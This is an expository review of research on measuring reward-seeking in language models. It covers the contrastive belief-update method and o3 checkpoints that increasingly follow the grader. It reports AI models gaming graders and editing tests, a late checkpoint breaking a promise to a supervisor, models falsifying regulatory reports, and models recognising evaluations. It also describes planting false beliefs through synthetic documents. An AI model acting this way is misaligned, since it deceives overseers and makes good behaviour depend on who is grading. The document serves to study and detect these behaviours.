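The sufficiency verifier never lowers the reward for naming extra features, so the model learned to pad its explanations. Late in training, it named eight features in a case where only three mattered. Its proxy score reached 0.940 while its true score fell. The outcome-only verifier had the highest selection error but did less damage, because it soon gave every explanation the same reward and the model stopped learning from it. Errors that rarely changed the ranking of explanations did little harm. In repeat experiments, training with the sufficiency verifier always led to a lower true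 score than training with the exact verifier, but the size of the gap varied.

Renaming the features, as Helff and colleagues renamed the trains, would not detect the padding, because a padded explanation still names enough features to settle the decision and so would pass before and after the change. A better test would vary a named feature that doesn't matter and show that the decision stays the same. But a tester would think of this only if they already considered it a fault to name irrelevant features, and not if they shared the verifier's standard that an explanation need only name enough features.

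Outdated knowledge has the same effect. When Arunkumar and colleagues removed one important rule from the verifier's program, the program gave the wrong decision for about 10% of all requests. A tester who checked it against the same outdated rules would find no errors, however many task-preserving changes they tried. Detecting the problem would take someone who knew about the missing rule, or evidence of the results of the program's real decisions.

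A tester can avoid judging whether two tasks are equivalent by planting a loophole. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants loopholes in text-based environments so that a program can check with certainty whether an agent has used them. This method shows whether an agent will exploit a known flaw, but not whether the real proxy has a flaw that the tester has missed.

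## Changing what a model believes is rewarded

A model that tries to get high scores from its grader, whatever its developer wants, would pass a reward-invariance test, because doubling the scores or adding potential shaping does not change which behavior scores best. A tester can expose such a model by changing what the grader rewards while keeping the developer's wishes the same. A model that seeks reward should then change its behavior, while one that follows the developer's wishes should not.

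The tester changes only what the model believes about the grader and leaves the reward process as it was. Training pushes any model toward the newly rewarded behavior, whatever its motives, so retraining the model with a different grader would not reveal them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues built a test on this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn high reward without seeking it in this sense. The boat that circles for power-ups, for example, earns plenty of reward but has no concept of a grader. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a model could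 learn a narrow cheat, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about reward.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers plant a belief through synthetic document finetuning, which means training the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat a false claim as true. One document, for example, says that OpenAI's graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, over ordinary loops. The documents describe only what somebody prefers and never show an AI model acting on that preference, because the model being trained might then imitate the behavior regardless of what it was pursuing.

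In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues trained models on documents describing one party's preference at a time. The method failed because behavior shifted about as much whichever party the documents described. For example, they trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it on documents in which EU law required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want its code to comply, and used comprehensions. They call this belief transfer. It would also undermine a test of the grader's influence, since a model that wants to serve its users could infer that they like whatever the grader rewards.

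The final method therefore plants two preferences that conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a feature f and the developer prefers its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse, and both copies do the same tasks. If R is the share of responses with feature f, the gap is

R(grader prefers f, developer prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, developer prefers f)

The gap is positive if the model followed the grader and negative if it followed the developer. Unlike in the simple design, the developer's supposed wishes also change, so a model that follows them should move in the opposite direction from a reward-seeker.

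For most comparisons, the team replaces each R with its log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), because a rate near 0 or 1 has little room to move. A little algebra shows what the gap can reveal. Suppose the grader's preference raises the log-odds of the favored feature by g and lowers those of the opposite feature by g, while the developer's preference does the same with d. The gap is then

(g − d) − (d − g) = 2(g − d)

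A gap of zero could mean that the model gives the two parties equal weight or that it ignores both, because the method measures only the grader's influence relative to the other party's.

Højmark and colleagues used three coding style choices that don't affect whether a program is correct: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail immediately. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, which they expected to have little influence. Each side of a conflict got 4,600 documents and about 10 million tokens, so that neither had more training.

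### Checking the method on models with known goals

The team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to test whether the gap identifies what a model pursues. One version learned to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python problems, every version's gaps favored its own target. For example, on the choice between comprehensions and loops, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 percentage points in favor of the grader over users.

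Across four sets of coding tasks, the method nearly always gave the right answer for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions. Results for the user-pleasing version were less clear, and on three of the four sets it leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to how that version was trained. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and when asked directly whose wishes it served, the user-pleasing version named users only 82% of the time, while the other two named their targets 99% and 94% of the time. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The training did move the gap toward users on all four sets, so the method detected the direction of the change even where it got the final ranking wrong. Comparing two versions of a model is therefore more trustworthy than testing one version alone.

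A second check used two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, trained by Redwood Research, a separate AI safety group. Redwood had trained them on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Averaged over the three rival parties, the gap in the grader's favor on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The planted documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of doing so would not explain the increase. Redwood also had the impression, from watching the training, that gpt-oss-120b had become the stronger reward-seeker.

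### How reward-seeking changed during the training of o3

The team then tested four checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints came from a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. They averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks.

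The gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against all three rivals, while the gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. For each of the grader's pairings, the calculated probability that the average gap had grown was 1.000. That figure accounts for the limited number of responses, but not for how the result might differ if another copy were trained on the same beliefs, because the team trained only one copy per condition. In a separate check, five repeats on a smaller model gave final rates between 82% and 86%, though any two repeats shared more than 80% of their documents.

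The trend also varied by task. It was clear on short Python problems, but on real programming exercises the probability of growth was only 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the rival. On tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

The researchers also planted beliefs about honesty, because a style choice harms nobody. One copy of the model believes that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy believes that the grader demands honesty and that leadership rewards finishing the task at all costs. The model then faces a task that it can finish only with a certain file-editing tool. To get access to the tool, it has to promise a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the model broke that promise.

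| Checkpoint | Grader believed to reward completion | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

In a second scenario, the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report. The difference was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. If a developer had tested the late checkpoint for honesty while it believed the grader wanted honesty, they would have seen it break a promise only 9% of the time and might have concluded that the model was fairly honest.

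### Other explanations for the trend

Later checkpoints might simply make more use of what the documents taught them, and they did mention the planted preferences more often in their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each of the grader's pairings. Despite this high probability, the check is limited, because on the ten sets of tasks they had added to the original four, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses recalled the preferences correctly.

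A harder problem is that the checkpoints almost never mentioned anyone's preferences except the grader's. In one response, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks and used them, but did not recall that the leadership wanted double ones. This is different from knowingly overriding the developer. The researchers argue that what a model recalls reflects what it pursues, since each of their three models with known goals remembered its own target's preferences best. The leadership-pleasing model gave the EU law's preference correctly only 27% of the time, but 100% of the time after training on the EU documents alone. So it could learn the fact, but the conflict with the leadership's preference suppressed it.

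The honesty scenario shows a deliberate choice more clearly, although the researchers picked it as an illustration. The late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then considered whether the grader would pass an honest admission that it could not do the task. It concluded that the tests would fail, and broke its promise.

A model might also associate coding style with graders more than with executives, and more so as it gets better at programming. The team suggests testing this with a grader that contradicts Python's official style guide, but has not yet done so. The honesty results are harder to explain this way because keeping a promise is not about programming.

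### Why not state the reward in the prompt?

Højmark and colleagues also tried a much easier approach, which was to state in the prompt that the grader prefers one style and the leadership another. When they also instructed a model to please a particular party, the method correctly identified that party. Without such an instruction, both the early and the late o3 checkpoints favored the grader, but the late one did not favor it consistently more than the early one. When the preferences were in the user's message, the gap between grader and leadership was 50 points for the early checkpoint and 48 for the late one, while the gap between grader and users rose from 56 to 69. When the preferences were in the more authoritative parts of the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

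One reason may be that a stated conflict between grader and leadership looks like a test. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, wrote in its reasoning, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?" When the preferences were in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favored the grader by 40 points over users and by 19 over the leadership. Adding one line that labeled the task a "subtle bug" changed these gaps to −5 and −9. A model that recognizes a test may choose the answer it thinks the real evaluator wants, and a reward-seeker has an incentive to do so.

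The team partly distrusts the prompt method because it does not show the growth in reward-seeking they expected. That is weak evidence, since someone who expected no growth could distrust the document method for the same reason. GPT-5.5's reversal is a better reason, because one line of text should not reverse a stable disposition. The late checkpoint also followed ordinary instructions less reliably than the early one, which would shrink its gaps in any test that relies on the prompt.

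*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* used a different prompt-based test and did find growth in reward-seeking. The model has to output a number, and a hint in the prompt indicates that violating the instructions would earn a reward. Late in o3's training, the model followed the hint more often than it had earlier. It did so when the prompt called the payoff a "score" or "grade", but not when it called it a "cost" or "loss". It followed the hint even when the researchers wrote it in an obscure programming language that the model had to decode without running the code. When told that a human would review its reasoning if it disobeyed, the late checkpoint sometimes decided that this was a bluff and disobeyed anyway. The released version of o3, which had safety training, followed the hint less often. Prompts can therefore reveal reward-seeking, but it is hard to tell how much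 there is when the model may not believe what the prompt says.

### What the planted documents may change

Training on documents produces a new model that can behave differently from the original, but the conclusions are about the original. Before this training, the three models with known goals took the action their target preferred in about 70% of a set of test scenarios. Afterward, they did so in between 37% and 46%. The target still had about three times as much influence as either of the other parties, so the documents weakened the disposition without reversing it.

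Both versions of the honesty documents, including the one in which the grader rewards completion, also made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than it had before the training. The researchers suspect that so many documents about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. Comparing the two copies cancels this side effect only if it is the same in both.

Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models before and after the documents. They could, for example, have given both versions the same large, varied set of prompts and checked whether the planted belief explained every difference in their responses.

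A small gap or no gap is also hard to interpret, because the model might not be seeking reward or the documents might not have worked. The team had to revise the documents and the training method many times before the planted beliefs reliably affected behavior, and a model can answer questions about a planted fact correctly yet fail to use it in a task. As with a reward-invariance test, a pass needs separate evidence that the change reached the model. For example, the tester could first train a copy of the model to please the grader and confirm that the same documents produce a gap in the copy.

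The method also depends on the model believing the documents. The researchers searched about 80,000 responses for signs of doubt and found one in which a model considered that the planted information might be a "red herring". The search could only find doubts the model wrote down. One of the researchers, in the discussion under the paper's online summary, expects that fake documents may stop working on more capable models, which could notice that a planted claim doesn't fit with everything else they know. Developers could also train models to recognize planted facts.

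The team leaves open the problem of finding a better way to change a model's beliefs. A tester could write the belief into the start of the model's reasoning or directly alter the model's internal activity. Adding the documents near the end of the model's original training, before it learns to act as an assistant, would make the experiment cleaner, but the developer would have to repeat all the later training.

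### Reward as an end or as a means

A model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for instance because it expects developers to retrain a model that scores badly. The second motive is more worrying because it gives the model no reason to please the grader once the grader can no longer affect that goal. While a grader is present, models with either motive do what they believe the grader prefers, so the gap does not distinguish them.

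Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that there are more than two possibilities. Besides high reward in the current episode, a model might want a high return for each action, or it might want developers to deploy it, even if that means giving up reward. All of these motives lead to nearly the same behavior in training.

To detect a model that wants reward for its own sake, Redwood Research suggests "honest tests". Developers give the model real control over its own training process inside a sealed environment, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about current reward should take the offer even if that means it won't be deployed, while a model with longer-term plans should decline. But the model has no particular reason to believe the developers, and training it to behave well in such tests may only teach it to distrust them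 more.

Commenters on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagree about what o3's behavior implies. One argues that a model with a hidden long-term goal would not follow such an obvious hint, because doing so would reveal that it is misaligned. Another replies that this checkpoint had little reason to hide anything, because nobody had yet trained it to appear well behaved. The same commenter adds that developers rarely respond to a small cheat with retraining drastic enough to remove a hidden goal.

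The team also lists adapting the belief method to this question as an open problem. A tester could keep the grader's preferences fixed and change whether the model believes the grader's verdict affects the model's long-term goal. A model that values approval for its own sake should behave the same either way, while one that uses approval as a means to that goal should stop seeking it when it believes the verdict has no effect. The tester would need some idea of what the long-term goal might be.

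### Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

The reverse design assumes that a model could come to pursue reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not usually produce such models. It describes reward as a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting trash in a can, it was probably processing information about trash at the time, so training strengthens trash-related computations. The robot may later learn that a button controls its reward, but nothing has trained it to want the button pressed. If it cares about trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

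The usual counterargument is that training selects agents that get high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness as a goal. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that comes with it. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching a red goal, training favors agents that seek the goal, or red things, just as strongly as agents that seek reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume it explores thoroughly enough to discover what pressing the button does.

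Turner does not claim that reward can never be the target, and expects capable agents to care about it to some degree. A later note limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* includes a reply that even such a method can produce an agent that pursues reward. In its example, an agent chooses between options, and which one is better occasionally changes. The agent learns to change its choice after five failures, when a switch has become likely enough to justify it. Although the training method does not model the environment, it has produced an inner procedure that does, and that uses this model to maximize reward.

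Unlike the trash robot, language models have already learned from text what tests, graders and scores are before reinforcement learning starts. If reasoning about its grader helps a model score well, Turner's mechanism would strengthen that reasoning. Turner calls this the most direct route to an agent that pursues reward, and notes that the essay does not analyze models that start from text. If training had taken this route in o3, one would expect the growing gap, though the experiment did not trace the cause inside the model.

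Højmark and colleagues' results do not refute Turner, because the two use different standards. By Turner's standard, a reward optimizer reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. None of the main experiments offered that choice. A program with single quotation marks still does its job, and the model that broke its promise did so to finish the task. A commenter on *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* similarly says that o3 wants to "solve the task" and would not seize control of its reward if it could. But in the commenter's view, o3's idea of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, which could make training unsafe for much the same reasons as reward optimization would.

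The results are evidence that a model's beliefs about its grader can change what it does, and that this influence grew in one training run. This influence is enough to make a model's good behavior depend on who it thinks is grading it, whether or not reward is its ultimate goal. An experiment closer to Turner's definition would plant the belief that the grader rewards leaving a task unfinished, while users and developers want it finished.
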